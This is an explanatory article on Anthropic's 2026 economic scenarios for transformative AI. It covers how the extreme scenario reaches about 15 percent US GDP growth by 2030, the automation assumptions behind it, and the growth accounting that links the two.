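# AI automation of most knowledge work and the prospect of 15 percent annual GDP growth

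## The 15 percent scenario and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already do some desk work, such as writing software, drafting documents and answering customers. If they came to do most of it, the economy might grow faster than it ever has. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, estimates that output per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900. Economists' estimates of how much AI will add to that pace differ by orders of magnitude. A scenario from September 2026, near the high end, has the United States economy growing by about 15 percent in a single year.

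The 15 percent figure comes from the most extreme of three scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). The paper models the United States up to 2030 under three sets of assumptions about AI, which it labels modest, substantial and extreme change. Five economists wrote it for the Anthropic Institute, a research group inside Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models. Anthropic set up the Institute under its co-founder Jack Clark and hired the paper's first author, Anton Korinek, who is on leave from the University of Virginia. The second author, Charles Jones, devised the theory of growth that the paper uses to describe how new ideas arise.

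Anthropic's public web version, *What will our economic future look like?*, describes the extreme scenario as one in which AI is more productive than people at the vast majority of knowledge-work tasks, carries out nearly all of them without a person, and creates essentially no new knowledge tasks for people to move into. Knowledge work here means the jobs of managers, professionals, salespeople and office staff, who make up 62.4 percent of US employment. According to Anthropic, this scenario would likely require quick adoption and recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI systems that do the research that produces better AI systems. Even then, firms do not use AI everywhere they could, so in 2030 it performs a little under half of today's knowledge work. The economy ends up 32 percent larger than it would have been without AI, and nearly 12 percent of the labour force is unemployed.

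Korinek and colleagues attach no probability to the scenarios and do not offer them as predictions. They chose the 2030 values for AI's reach, use and productivity themselves, and the model calculates what those values imply. The 15 percent growth figure is therefore conditional on those choices, not a forecast by Anthropic. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, coauthor Peter McCrory described the exercise as an aid to planning and said that the scenarios are "not predetermined".

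The assumptions deserve close scrutiny because Anthropic, the publisher, sells AI and gains if people believe that AI will transform the economy, though a scenario with 12 percent unemployment is not good advertising. Eighteen outside economists, including Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, commented on a draft. Their comments led to changes in the model, so that AI can raise the return to capital, for instance, and wages in exposed and unexposed occupations can diverge. Anthropic did not ask the reviewers to endorse the conclusions, and it reports some of their objections. Some felt that the extreme case works better as a thought experiment than as a scenario. Others felt that the modest case understates what the data already show, and more than one argued that the authors may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. The reviewers as a group therefore did not conclude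 that 15 percent is too high.

All three scenarios start from the same assessment of AI use in mid-2026. Each is compared with a no-AI path, in which output grows by 2 percent a year without AI.

| Scenario | GDP at the start of 2030, compared with the no-AI path | GDP growth over the twelve months to January 2030 | GDP in 2030, at 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6 percent higher | 2.4 percent | $34.1 trillion |
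| Substantial | 8.3 percent higher | 5.4 percent | $36.3 trillion |
| Extreme | 32.4 percent higher | 15.4 percent | $44.4 trillion |

The modest scenario is close to the cautious academic estimates, and the substantial one matches what banks and consultancies forecast in 2023. Even the substantial scenario has a higher growth rate than the best year of the 1990s dot-com boom, which was 4.7 percent in 1999. The extreme scenario is far outside both groups of forecasts, and the authors compare it instead with studies of what would happen if AI could match people at all cognitive work.

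### Output, productivity and the workers' share

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of the goods and services that an economy produces, as Korinek explained on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He added that it is also a rough measure of economic welfare, with some important distinctions. Real GDP removes the effect of price changes, so it rises only when the economy produces more. Household production lies largely outside GDP, so Korinek and colleagues put no value on what people do with AI at home. Their figures would therefore miss part of what people gain.

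GDP per head is GDP divided by the population. The difference matters for comparisons over long periods, since a country's GDP can grow simply because its population does. It matters little here because the labour force in the scenario grows by only a third of a percent a year, so almost all of the 15.4 percent is growth per person.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. Economists find it by subtraction, using the identity

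growth of GDP = labour share × growth of labour + capital share × growth of capital + growth of TFP.

On the no-AI path, labour grows by 0.33 percent a year and earns 60 percent of income, so it contributes 0.2 percentage points to GDP growth. Capital grows by 2 percent and earns 40 percent, so it contributes 0.8 points. Total factor productivity (TFP), a measure of efficiency, grows by 1 percent, which brings GDP growth to 2 percent. In the last year of the extreme scenario, TFP grows by 7.3 percent, which is very high by historical standards but less than half of the 15.4 percent GDP growth. Since the labour force barely grows, the rest has to come from a rapidly rising stock of machines, buildings and computers, which by 2030 is 56 percent larger than on the no-AI path.

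The labour share in that identity is the part of national income paid to workers. The rest, the capital share, goes to the owners of everything else that produces income. Korinek and colleagues start from a labour share of 60 percent, the conventional value for the United States. Estimates vary with what is counted, and Axios reports a record low of 53 percent for the second quarter of 2026. In the extreme scenario the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent in under four years. The economy is by then a third larger than it would have been without AI, so workers as a group earn about as much as they would have without it.

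### Growth rates and levels

The 15.4 percent is a logarithmic change. Korinek and colleagues subtract the natural logarithm of GDP at the start of the year from the logarithm at the end and get 0.154. The ordinary growth rate is about 16.6 percent, because e to the power 0.154 is about 1.166, so GDP is roughly 16.6 percent larger in January 2030 than in January 2029. The two measures are almost identical at 2 percent, and the gap widens as growth speeds up. The logarithmic form makes doubling times easy to work out. The logarithm of 2 is 0.693, and dividing that by 0.154 gives 4.5, so an economy that kept up this pace would double every four and a half years, compared with about 35 years at 2 percent.

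The 15 percent rate applies only to the final twelve months of the extreme scenario, when growth is fastest. GDP rises by 40 percent over the full three and a half years from mid-2026, an average of about 10 percent a year. Without the last year, the average is about 7 percent. Growth is accelerating sharply when the model's projection ends.

For these reasons, Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, advise people to start with levels, by asking how much richer the country will be in 15 years, and then work out the growth rate. Both economists doubt that growth will reach double digits in the next 10 to 15 years and have bet against 15 percent, and Moll was one of the eighteen reviewers. An answer of "twice as rich" sounds bold but implies growth of 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent a year, the extreme scenario's final rate in ordinary terms, would make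 the country ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Moll and Imas add that growth will not jump overnight, so after a slow start it would have to be even faster later to reach the same level.

Following this advice makes the scenario look more modest than the headline rate does. A level 32.4 percent above the no-AI path is about 14 years of ordinary growth at 2 percent, so the US economy would be as large in January 2030 as it would otherwise have been in early 2044. The authors convert the gain in the modest scenario the same way, to ten extra months of normal growth. Adding 14 years of growth to the usual amount within three and a half years would still be unprecedented, but it is a finite amount that one can try to imagine.

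The distinction also determines how long fast growth can last. Suppose a technology makes an economy 32.4 percent more productive and then yields no further gains. Output moves to a higher path, and growth returns to its old rate afterwards. Economists call this a level effect. While it is under way, it looks like faster growth. The gain adds about 8 percentage points to annual growth if it arrives over three and a half years, but only about 1.4 points if it arrives over twenty. A growth effect changes the rate at which the economy improves from then on.

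Nearly all of the growth in the extreme scenario comes from level effects that arrive in quick succession, as AI takes over more tasks and does each of them more cheaply. In the model, AI also speeds up the discovery of new ideas, but growth in the stock of ideas rises only from 1.67 to 2.02 percent a year by 2030. AI can take over no more than all knowledge work, though the savings on each task could keep growing. Korinek and colleagues do not run the model past 2030, largely because it leaves out robots that could do physical work. The doubling time of four and a half years is therefore only calculated from the growth rate, and they have not modelled an economy that grows that fast for long enough to double.

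### Explosive growth and singularities

Fifteen percent is high, but people who expect a great deal from AI often name higher figures. Moll and Imas collect several forecasts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness" discusses 30 percent or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has advised people to expect economic "doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100 percent a year. The closest figure in the academic literature comes from Korinek's own earlier work. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a compendium by the economist Tom Cunningham, lists a 2024 study by Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which AI automates all work within 20 years and growth rises to about 18 percent a year.

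The scenario's 15 percent growth falls short of "explosive growth" as this literature defines the term. Davidson, whose report examines whether such growth could occur by 2100, defines it as growth of more than 30 percent a year in gross world product, the combined output of all countries. At 30 percent, output doubles in a little over two and a half years. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, uses a looser definition, growth an order of magnitude faster than today's. Growth of 15 percent in the United States, more than seven times the normal rate, comes close to that. The scenario also concerns one country rather than the world. A country can grow quickly by drawing in capital from abroad, which Korinek and colleagues allow for, but the world as a whole cannot. Growth of 15 percent is therefore easier to reach in the United States than worldwide.

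A singularity is more extreme still. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, separate two cases that people often confuse. In the first, growth rates rise without limit but are finite at every moment. In the second, output becomes infinite at a definite date, which is a singularity in the strict sense. Their simplest example of the second is a technology level A whose increase per year equals A raised to the power 1 + φ. If φ is greater than zero, the growth rate rises as A rises, and A passes every finite number before the date 1/(φA₀^φ), where A₀ is the starting level. No physical economy can do this. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) acknowledges this limit but still treats a strong acceleration as possible. In practice, the equation describes growth that speeds up until something outside the equation stops it.

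Charles Jones is an author of both that analysis and the Anthropic paper, but the Anthropic model cannot produce a singularity. The model fixes the path of AI's improvement in advance, so new ideas cannot make AI itself better. The authors therefore consider their estimate of AI's effect on innovation likely a lower bound.

The extreme scenario would break two regularities that have held since the industrial era began: output per head grows at a roughly constant rate over the long run, and labour's share of output stays roughly constant. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) call these the Kaldor facts, after the economist who identified them in 1957, and argue that both would fail if machines became good enough substitutes for workers in general. They also point out that growth accelerated once before, at the Industrial Revolution, so steady 2 percent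 growth is recent by the standards of economic history.

For growth to reach 15 percent by 2030 in the way Korinek and colleagues describe, six things would have to hold together:

- AI can affect about 80 percent of knowledge work by 2030 and more than doubles productivity on the tasks where firms use it.
- Firms use AI for 60 percent of the work it could affect, up from about 10 percent in mid-2026.
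- AI systems do much of the research that improves AI, without which Anthropic's team thinks such capabilities unlikely.
- The work that AI leaves to people, from construction to cooking, expands fast enough that shortages there do not hold back everything else.
- Investors supply a far larger stock of capital within a few years, in return for a moderately higher profit.
- Households, firms and governments buy the extra output, even with nearly 12 percent of the labour force unemployed.

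## What AI would have to be able to do

In the extreme scenario, AI outperforms people at the vast majority of knowledge-work tasks. The model represents this with four numbers, which imply something well short of the end of office work.

The affected mass is the share of the economy's labour tasks that AI can affect, with each task weighted by what employers paid for it before AI. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5 for the start of 2030. In the model, AI affects only knowledge work, which makes up 62.4 percent of the weighted total, so 0.5 amounts to 80 percent of knowledge work.

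The gain per task is 0.80 in natural logarithms. Since e to the power −0.8 is 0.45, doing a task costs 55 percent less with AI than without it, and the same money pays for about 2.2 times as much work. The automation share is 0.9, so AI alone does nine in ten of the jobs that firms give it, and a worker does the tenth with its help. The reinstatement ratio is zero, so AI creates no new knowledge tasks for people, however many it takes over.

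| Assumption | Latest measurement | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected mass, as a share of all labour tasks | 0.14 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Affected mass, as a share of knowledge work | 22 percent | 32 percent | 48 percent | 80 percent |
| Gain per task, in logarithms | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Automation share | about 0.5 in chat, 0.75 in business software | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
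| Reinstatement ratio | about 0.5 from 1987 to 2017 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Share of knowledge work that AI performs | about 2 percent | 6 percent | 19 percent | 48 percent |

The last row also depends on the diffusion share, the fraction of the work AI could do that firms give to it, which is 0.6 in the extreme scenario. AI therefore performs 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percent, of the economy's labour tasks in 2030, which amounts to 48 percent of knowledge work. Workers take part in a tenth of the work AI performs, so people still do about 57 percent of knowledge work, nearly all of it without AI. They also do all the work in other occupations, such as building and cooking.

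### Able, better, used, replaced

Arguments about AI and jobs often conflate four claims: that AI can do a task, that it does the task better than a person, that firms use it for the task, and that it replaces the person. Contract review, an example from Korinek and colleagues, helps distinguish them. Suppose a company has 100 contracts to review in 2030, and each review costs $100 in lawyer's time.

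AI can do the task if it can produce a review that the company would accept. It is better than the lawyer, in the model's sense, if an acceptable review costs less. At a gain of 0.80, the review costs about $45, including the time someone spends checking it. An AI that matched an ordinary lawyer for $45 would meet the condition, even if the best lawyers read contracts more shrewdly.

The company might not use AI for every review that AI could do. At the average adoption rate in the extreme scenario, it uses AI in 60 of the 100 reviews, and the lawyer does the other 40 as before, although AI could have done them for less. AI does 54 of the 60 on its own and helps the lawyer with the other 6, so the lawyer still works on 46 of the 100. The same calculation gives 70 in the substantial scenario and 90 in the modest one.

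A lawyer who loses 54 reviews does not necessarily lose the job either, since reviewing contracts is only part of it. Anthropic lists representing clients in court, for example, among the tasks AI still cannot do. Companies that already use AI seem to be adjusting gradually. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found few layoffs but reduced hiring, and the most valuable uses often involved reorganising people's roles. These companies are Anthropic's own customers, so the findings may not hold for firms in general.

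A nurse's day, the example on Anthropic's web page, includes all the ways AI could affect work. AI cannot bathe a patient. It can help the nurse draft discharge instructions, monitor patients remotely and plan the shift. It may chart vital signs and order supplies without her. It also brings work she did not have before, such as checking how well an AI triages patients or reviewing a care plan it has proposed. In the extreme scenario, nine-tenths of what AI does would be work it does alone, like the charting and ordering, one-tenth would be help like that with discharge instructions, and there would be no new checking work.

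Nursing also shows that the boundary around knowledge work is rough. Anthropic names it as a job that displaced programmers might move into, because AI affects it less. But in the technical paper, Korinek and colleagues class all healthcare practitioners as knowledge workers, along with teachers and sales staff. Everything a nurse does, including bathing patients, therefore counts towards the 62.4 percent. If nurses, teachers and shop assistants keep a good part of their present work, AI has to take over nearly everything that programmers, accountants and clerks do for the average to reach the 80 percent figure.

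### How much knowledge work AI can reach

The 2030 values for AI's reach come from ratings in *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou and colleagues, 2023). The paper rated whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could at least halve the time needed for each task in US occupations. A task scores 1 if the model alone could do this, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. Korinek and colleagues took 0.2 as the low end of the range these ratings imply, 0.3 as the middle, and 0.5 as a point near the high end.

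The ratings put 94 percent of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations within reach of a language model, and 90 percent in office and administrative work. They refer to the models of early 2023, so they may well understate what current systems can do. But a model that can double a worker's speed cannot necessarily do the work without the worker. The ratings therefore support a large affected mass but are no evidence for a high automation share.

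The starting value of 0.14 comes instead from observed exposure, a measure built by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic. They take the official US list of tasks for about 800 occupations and keep the tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated as feasible. A task then counts as covered if Claude's logs contain enough work-related use of Claude for it. Use that automates the task gets full weight, and use that assists a person gets half. Finally, they average over each occupation's tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on them.

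By this measure, AI covers 33 percent of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with the 94 percent estimated from the ratings. Computer programmers have the highest score of any occupation, at 75 percent. Thirty percent of workers score zero, including cooks, mechanics and lifeguards. Korinek and colleagues find an average of 0.22 for knowledge work, 0.01 for everything else and 0.14 overall. They call the figure conservative, partly because the data are from late 2025.

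The present value of 0.14 is based on what people do with one company's AI, while the 2030 value of 0.5 is a judgement about what is possible, so some of the gap must come from slow adoption rather than a lack of ability. For example, Eloundou and colleagues gave authorising drug refills the top score, and the Anthropic economists agree that a language model could speed it up. But they had not seen Claude doing it, so the calibration counts it as out of reach. AI's true reach in 2026 is therefore probably well above 0.14, in which case firms are using an even smaller share of it than the model's 10 percent.

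Another problem with usage logs is that Claude's users are not a cross-section of the workforce. Computing and mathematical workers hold 3.4 percent of US jobs but account for 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 percent of those through its enterprise channel, according to *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut 2026). So an occupation can score low because few of its members use Claude, even if AI could do much of their work. Yin and Ogut rebuilt the Anthropic measure and tested how well it predicts employment after 2022. When they reweighted the users to match the workforce, the estimated effect shrank by 93 percent and was no longer distinguishable from zero. With data from Microsoft's Copilot, whose users are closer to the average worker, it shrank by 42 percent. These results don't show whether 0.14 is too high or too low, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact number.

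Despite its faults, the measure offers an early test of the scenarios. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI's reach follows an S-shaped curve from its 2026 value to its 2030 value. In the extreme scenario, it reaches about 30 percent of knowledge work at the start of 2027 and 47 percent at the start of 2028, compared with 32 percent at the start of 2028 in the substantial scenario and 26 percent in the modest one. The latest usage data do not suggest a sharp rise. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), at least a quarter of tasks had been done with Claude in about 49 percent of occupations by February 2026, almost the same share as three months earlier, and few new kinds of task had appeared.

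People's expectations depend heavily on how they are asked. In August 2026 Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks were routine emails, bookkeeping, tax returns, a commercial contract, a working software product, a publishable scientific study, an online business with no employees and a Nobel-level discovery. The median respondent expected AI to be able to do six of the eight by 2030, and the extreme scenario corresponds to about seven. But when knowledge workers estimated the share of their own working hours that AI could handle by 2030, their median answer was 27 percent, while their answers about the eight tasks implied 71 percent.

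Anthropic's staff have expectations much closer to the extreme scenario. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of them expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of US workers. The staff see stronger AI than most people do, and AI is best at the kind of work they do. Their answer may be right about Anthropic without being right about insurance offices or schools.

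### Whole projects: the Remote Labor Index

Ratings and usage logs cover individual tasks. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests whether AI can finish a whole piece of paid work. It gives real freelance projects to AI agents, which are systems that carry out many steps without supervision. The score is the percentage of projects in which judges find the result at least as good as a human professional's.

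When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic announced its model Claude Fable 5.2 and reported that it scored 41.3 percent, compared with about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This rise over thirteen months is among the best evidence that AI's range of tasks can grow as fast as the extreme scenario requires.

The model's closest equivalent to the index is the share of knowledge work that AI could do outright. In the extreme scenario this is 90 percent of the 80 percent within reach, or 72 percent. The index probably overstates AI's ability to do knowledge work in general, because it covers freelance projects, which a client can describe in a brief, hand to a stranger and judge by the finished product. Managing a team, calming a customer or knowing why a department dropped a supplier last year can't be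 handed over in that way. AI's score on the index therefore doesn't show that it is more than halfway to 72 percent.

The index also gives no credit for a project that AI does nearly well enough, though a person might have finished it in a fraction of the usual time, a gain the model would count as augmentation. The index does not measure how much money AI saves, either. At a score of 41 percent, a client who cannot tell in advance which results are good has to check all of them, and the cost of checking reduces the savings.

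### How much cheaper AI makes a task

The measured gains that Korinek and colleagues rely on lie between 0.30 and 0.45, which means that a worker gets 35 to 57 percent more done. They come from field trials and from firms that adopted AI early, including Anthropic, and are meant to be all-in figures. In the modest scenario, the gain starts at 0.30 and stays there. It starts at 0.35 in the substantial scenario. In the extreme scenario, it starts at 0.45 and grows by 0.10 a year until it reaches 0.80.

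In 2025 Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory of Anthropic used Claude conversations to estimate a much larger gain of 1.6 in logarithms, which would make a task about five times as fast. The conversation logs leave out any checking and correcting that users do afterwards. Korinek and colleagues use 0.80 in their extreme scenario, which assumes that by 2030 firms realise half of the logarithmic gain that the conversations suggest. Firms realise roughly a quarter of it today.

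The extreme scenario assumes a larger cost saving per task than two earlier papers do. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online comparison of published assumptions, lists an average saving of 27 percent for Daron Acemoglu and 40 percent for Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, both from 2024. Expressed in the same way, the savings in the three scenarios are 26, 36 and 55 percent. The comparison is inexact because the definitions differ somewhat and the two earlier papers look ten years ahead. The share of the economy that AI affects in the extreme scenario is not unusual, since Aghion and Bunel treat tasks worth 60 percent of GDP as exposed to AI.

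Reports from people who use AI at work are consistent with a gain of this size on some tasks. In a survey by Sacher and colleagues, 26 percent of US adults who use AI at work said that a task well suited to AI takes a quarter of the usual time or less, a gain of at least 1.39. Among Anthropic staff, 59 percent gave that answer. In the larger survey by Korinek and colleagues, the median answer was a gain of 0.44, and about 30 percent of respondents expected no time saving.

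These questions were about tasks that suit AI, but the 0.80 has to be an average over everything firms use AI for. As AI spreads from the easiest work to harder work, that average could stall even while the technology improves. Compute also costs money. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), conversations in which Claude built an app used more than three times as much computation as the median conversation, and conversations about higher-paid work generally used more.

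Future gains could be larger than those in the published trials, because newer models have overtaken the ones tested and people learn to use AI better. In the March data, users who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 4 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users, even when Anthropic compared the same tasks, models and countries. But the longer-standing users may be more capable to begin with, and 4 points is far from a doubling. An average gain of 0.80 by 2030 would need much better AI than these trials tested, and practice alone would not be enough.

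### How much AI does alone

For the automation share, Korinek and colleagues use the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on what people do with Claude. The index sorts conversations into automation, where the user delegates a task and Claude carries it out, and augmentation, where the user works on the task with Claude by revising, learning or asking for feedback.

In September 2025 Anthropic classed about 50 percent of conversations on Claude.ai, its chat service, as automation. The share was 77 percent for business use through the API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. The modest and substantial scenarios assume that roughly these two shares will hold to 2030. The extreme scenario's share of 0.9 describes an economy in which people normally use AI through agents.

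Later readings have not moved towards 0.9. In Anthropic's January 2026 report, augmentation rose to just over half of Claude.ai conversations. PPC Land, a trade publication, puts the share at 52 percent in November 2025 and 53 percent in February 2026. Automation through the API fell sharply over the same months. The fall may partly be an artefact of how the index counts tasks. Anthropic explains that its coding agent, Claude Code, splits a job into many small requests, and the index labels each one as a separate task.

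The products people use seem to matter more than these averages suggest. In its June report, Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two-thirds of the difference arose because users handed over more of the work on the same tasks. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat but only one instruction in Claude Code. If office workers move from chat to agents, the automation share could rise quickly without any improvement in the underlying model.

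In the June data, Claude produced more in conversations about higher-paid work, but the users also took 1.5 times as many turns as those doing lower-paid work. People were staying involved where the work was most valuable, which is a reason to doubt the extreme scenario, in which AI does nine-tenths of such work alone.

The larger difficulty is that the index and the model define automation differently. The index counts a task as automated even though a person typed the request and received the answer, while an automated task in the model involves no worker, and the whole wage for it goes to the owners of capital. Today's automation share in the model's sense is therefore likely to be below the 50 and 77 percent in the logs. However, the index counts a quick question and a long agent session equally, and an average weighted by the amount of work done would probably show more delegation.

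Anthropic is an extreme case of such delegation, and people there are still involved in the work. By August 2026 its interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that an employee worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Output per person and the number of contracts the company processed both rose, but human attention became the bottleneck. Reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical employees half of their working week. To reach an automation share of 0.9, firms would have to trust most of this kind of output without reading it, or have other AI systems check it.

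### New work for people

New technologies have usually created tasks for workers as well as removing them. The reinstatement ratio measures the new tasks relative to those lost to machines. Korinek and colleagues take their historical figures from a 2019 study by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. New tasks roughly kept pace with lost ones from 1947 to 1987, but the ratio was about 0.5 from 1987 to 2017. The modest scenario keeps it at 0.5, the substantial one halves it, and the extreme one sets it to zero, which has no precedent in either period.

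New tasks are already appearing where people use AI most. Employees at Anthropic now do what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", which includes monitoring AI agents' progress and building tools that show what the agents are doing. Hiring managers there now put more weight on autonomy and judgement than on technical knowledge. The nurse who reviews an AI's care plan is doing the same kind of work. For the ratio to be exactly zero, either AI must soon do this supervision too, or there must be too little of it to matter.

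The case for a low ratio is that AI, unlike earlier machines, can take on new tasks as they arise. A worker who lost a job to a loom could move to office work that no loom could do. If AI can do 72 percent of knowledge work outright, it can presumably do a similar share of the new knowledge tasks people invent, leaving 28 percent for workers. Multiplying the ratio of the past few decades by 28 percent gives about 0.14, and doing the same with the post-war ratio of about one gives 0.28. This rough estimate suggests that a ratio of zero is slightly too pessimistic about new work. With a ratio of 0.14, the net loss of labour tasks to AI in 2030 would be 23 percent of the economy's total instead of 27 percent.

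## How the model gets from automation to 15 percent growth

The extreme scenario makes five assumptions about AI: its reach, how far firms use it, the saving on each task, the share of work it does alone and the new work it creates. A few multiplications and an adjustment for capital turn these into growth of 15.4 percent. Readers can do most of the calculation by hand, and the point where their result differs from the published figure shows what limits output in the scenario.

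### Giving each task to the cheaper producer

Korinek and colleagues treat the economy as a very long list of tasks, from reviewing a contract to laying a floor, which together produce everything that people buy. Economists call this a task-based model. Either labour or capital can do a task. Capital means machines, buildings and computers, and it includes AI, which runs on computers. For a single performance of a task, the rule is

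output = ideas × worker's productivity × labour + machine's productivity × capital.

The ideas term stands for the stock of useful knowledge, which makes people better at every task. The two halves of the formula are added together, so a worker and a machine are interchangeable within a task, and a firm gives the whole task to whichever costs less. The worker's cost is her wage divided by her output, and the machine's cost is its rent divided by its output.

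In the contract example, the lawyer charges $100 and AI costs $45, so AI does the work. AI would also do the work if it cost $99, but the country would then be hardly any richer, because the gain comes from the difference in cost.

By 2030, AI has also increased demand for capital, pushing its rental price up by about 16 percent, and knowledge workers earn 11.5 percent less than they would have without AI. The same review then costs about $52 from AI and $88.50 from the lawyer. This gap is smaller than before, but firms still have no reason to switch back to lawyers.

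The last ingredient is how tasks combine into total output. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, which makes tasks complements: more of one does not fully make up for too little of another. They take the value from earlier research, which traces it to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and they acknowledge that other estimates lie on both sides of 1. At 0.5, their formula for total output simplifies to

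Y = 1 ÷ Σ (ω² ÷ y),

where y is the amount of each task, ω is the task's share of spending before AI, and Σ means adding up over all tasks. Take an economy with only two tasks, each with half of the spending. Doubling one of them raises total output by a third. If the tasks were perfect substitutes, output would rise by half.

### The productivity gain

The economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that the gain in total factor productivity (TFP) can be estimated without knowing how all these tasks fit together. Suppose contract reviews take up 1 percent of all spending and become 10 percent cheaper. The economy can then produce the same reviews with a tenth fewer resources, which frees 0.1 percent of all resources and so raises TFP by 0.1 percent. Under Hulten's theorem, the total gain is the sum of the tasks' percentage cost savings, each weighted by the task's share of spending. The theorem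 holds for small changes in any efficient economy with constant returns to scale, where doubling all inputs doubles output.

In the model, the theorem becomes

TFP gain ≈ labour share × m × d × a,

where m is the share of labour tasks that AI can affect, d is the share of that work for which firms use it, and a is the gain per task. The labour share appears because m counts tasks by the wages they earned before AI, and wages make up only 60 percent of spending. AI leaves alone the other 40 percent, the tasks that machines already did.

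For the extreme scenario, the calculation has three steps:

- 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30, so AI does 30 percent of the economy's labour tasks.
- 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24, the saving as a share of the wage bill.
- 0.24 × 0.60 = 0.144, the rise in TFP in logarithms, or about 15 percent.

As AI's tasks get cheaper, they take up a smaller share of spending, so further savings on them count for less. The log gain in TFP would be 0.144 if the shares stayed constant, as in the shortcut, and 0.104 if people bought all tasks in fixed proportions. With the elasticity of 0.5, it is 0.122. A slightly faster flow of new ideas raises the total to 0.126, which matches the published 13.4 percent rise in TFP.

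The formula does not include the automation share. A contract review that costs 55 percent less raises TFP by the same amount whether AI does it alone or helps the lawyer do it in less than half the time. But whether AI automates the review or assists the lawyer greatly affects who receives the gain and how much GDP grows.

### From productivity to output

GDP in the extreme scenario rises by 32.4 percent, far more than TFP does. Most of the difference comes from additional capital. When AI takes over a review that a lawyer used to do, the lawyer can do other work, but running the AI takes more computers. Output grows both because there are more machines and because they are better.

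Korinek and colleagues calculate output per worker from an identity. The labour share is the average wage divided by output per worker, so output per worker is the average wage divided by the labour share. AI changes output through four terms:

- The savings on tasks add m × d × a, or 0.240.
- The work that moves from people to machines adds 0.9 × 0.30, or 0.270, because AI does nine-tenths of its jobs alone. The whole payment for an automated task goes to the owners of capital, so the labour share falls by this much however small the saving.
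- The work left to people has become expensive relative to AI's work, so it claims a larger share of spending. This subtracts 0.5 × 0.270 × 0.80, or 0.108.
- Capital becomes more expensive, which subtracts 0.056.

The total is 0.346, or a rise of about 41 percent in output per worker.

The last of these terms depends on the rental price of capital. If that price didn't change, firms in the extreme scenario would want 0.645 more capital in logarithms, nearly double the stock. Investors supply more capital only for a higher return. In the model, each 1 percent rise in the rental price increases the capital supplied by 3 percent and reduces the amount firms want by about 0.83 percent. The rental price therefore rises by 0.645/3.83, or 0.168 in logarithms, which increases the capital stock by 0.505 in logarithms, or 66 percent.

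The growth identity for GDP gives the same answer more directly. Capital earns 40 percent of income, so a 0.505 increase in capital per worker adds 0.202 to output per worker. TFP adds another 0.144, for a total of 0.346. By this accounting, more than half of the gain in output comes from more capital per worker. If AI only assisted workers and automated nothing, the TFP gain would be the same, but the economy would need much less new capital and output per worker would rise by about 0.22.

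### Why the shortcut gives too much

The published figure of 32.4 percent is 0.281 in logarithms, so the hand calculation is about a fifth too high. Its use of formulas meant for small changes doesn't explain the gap, because solving the model's exact equations for an economy in which workers change occupation freely gives about 0.36, slightly more than the hand calculation. The exact equations give a smaller TFP gain, but they also let capital's share of income rise as AI takes over tasks, so the additional machines add more to output. These two corrections to output roughly cancel.

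The shortfall arises because workers can't move freely between occupations. If they could, employment in knowledge work would fall by about 23 percent, and employment in all other occupations would rise by 39 percent. In the extreme scenario, knowledge work loses nearly that many workers, but employment in other occupations grows by less than 15 percent, because a programmer can't quickly become an electrician. Many of the remaining displaced workers are unemployed and produce nothing.

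Unemployment accounts for only part of the lost output. In a variant of the scenario, Korinek and colleagues let wages in knowledge work fall as far as needed to keep everyone employed, and GDP still rises by only 36.6 percent (0.31 in logarithms). Nearly all knowledge workers keep their jobs, at wages 42 percent below the no-AI path, but their work adds little. More than half of the 0.08 gap in log GDP between the frictionless economy and the published result therefore comes from people staying in the wrong jobs. The rest comes from slow wage adjustment and the resulting unemployment.

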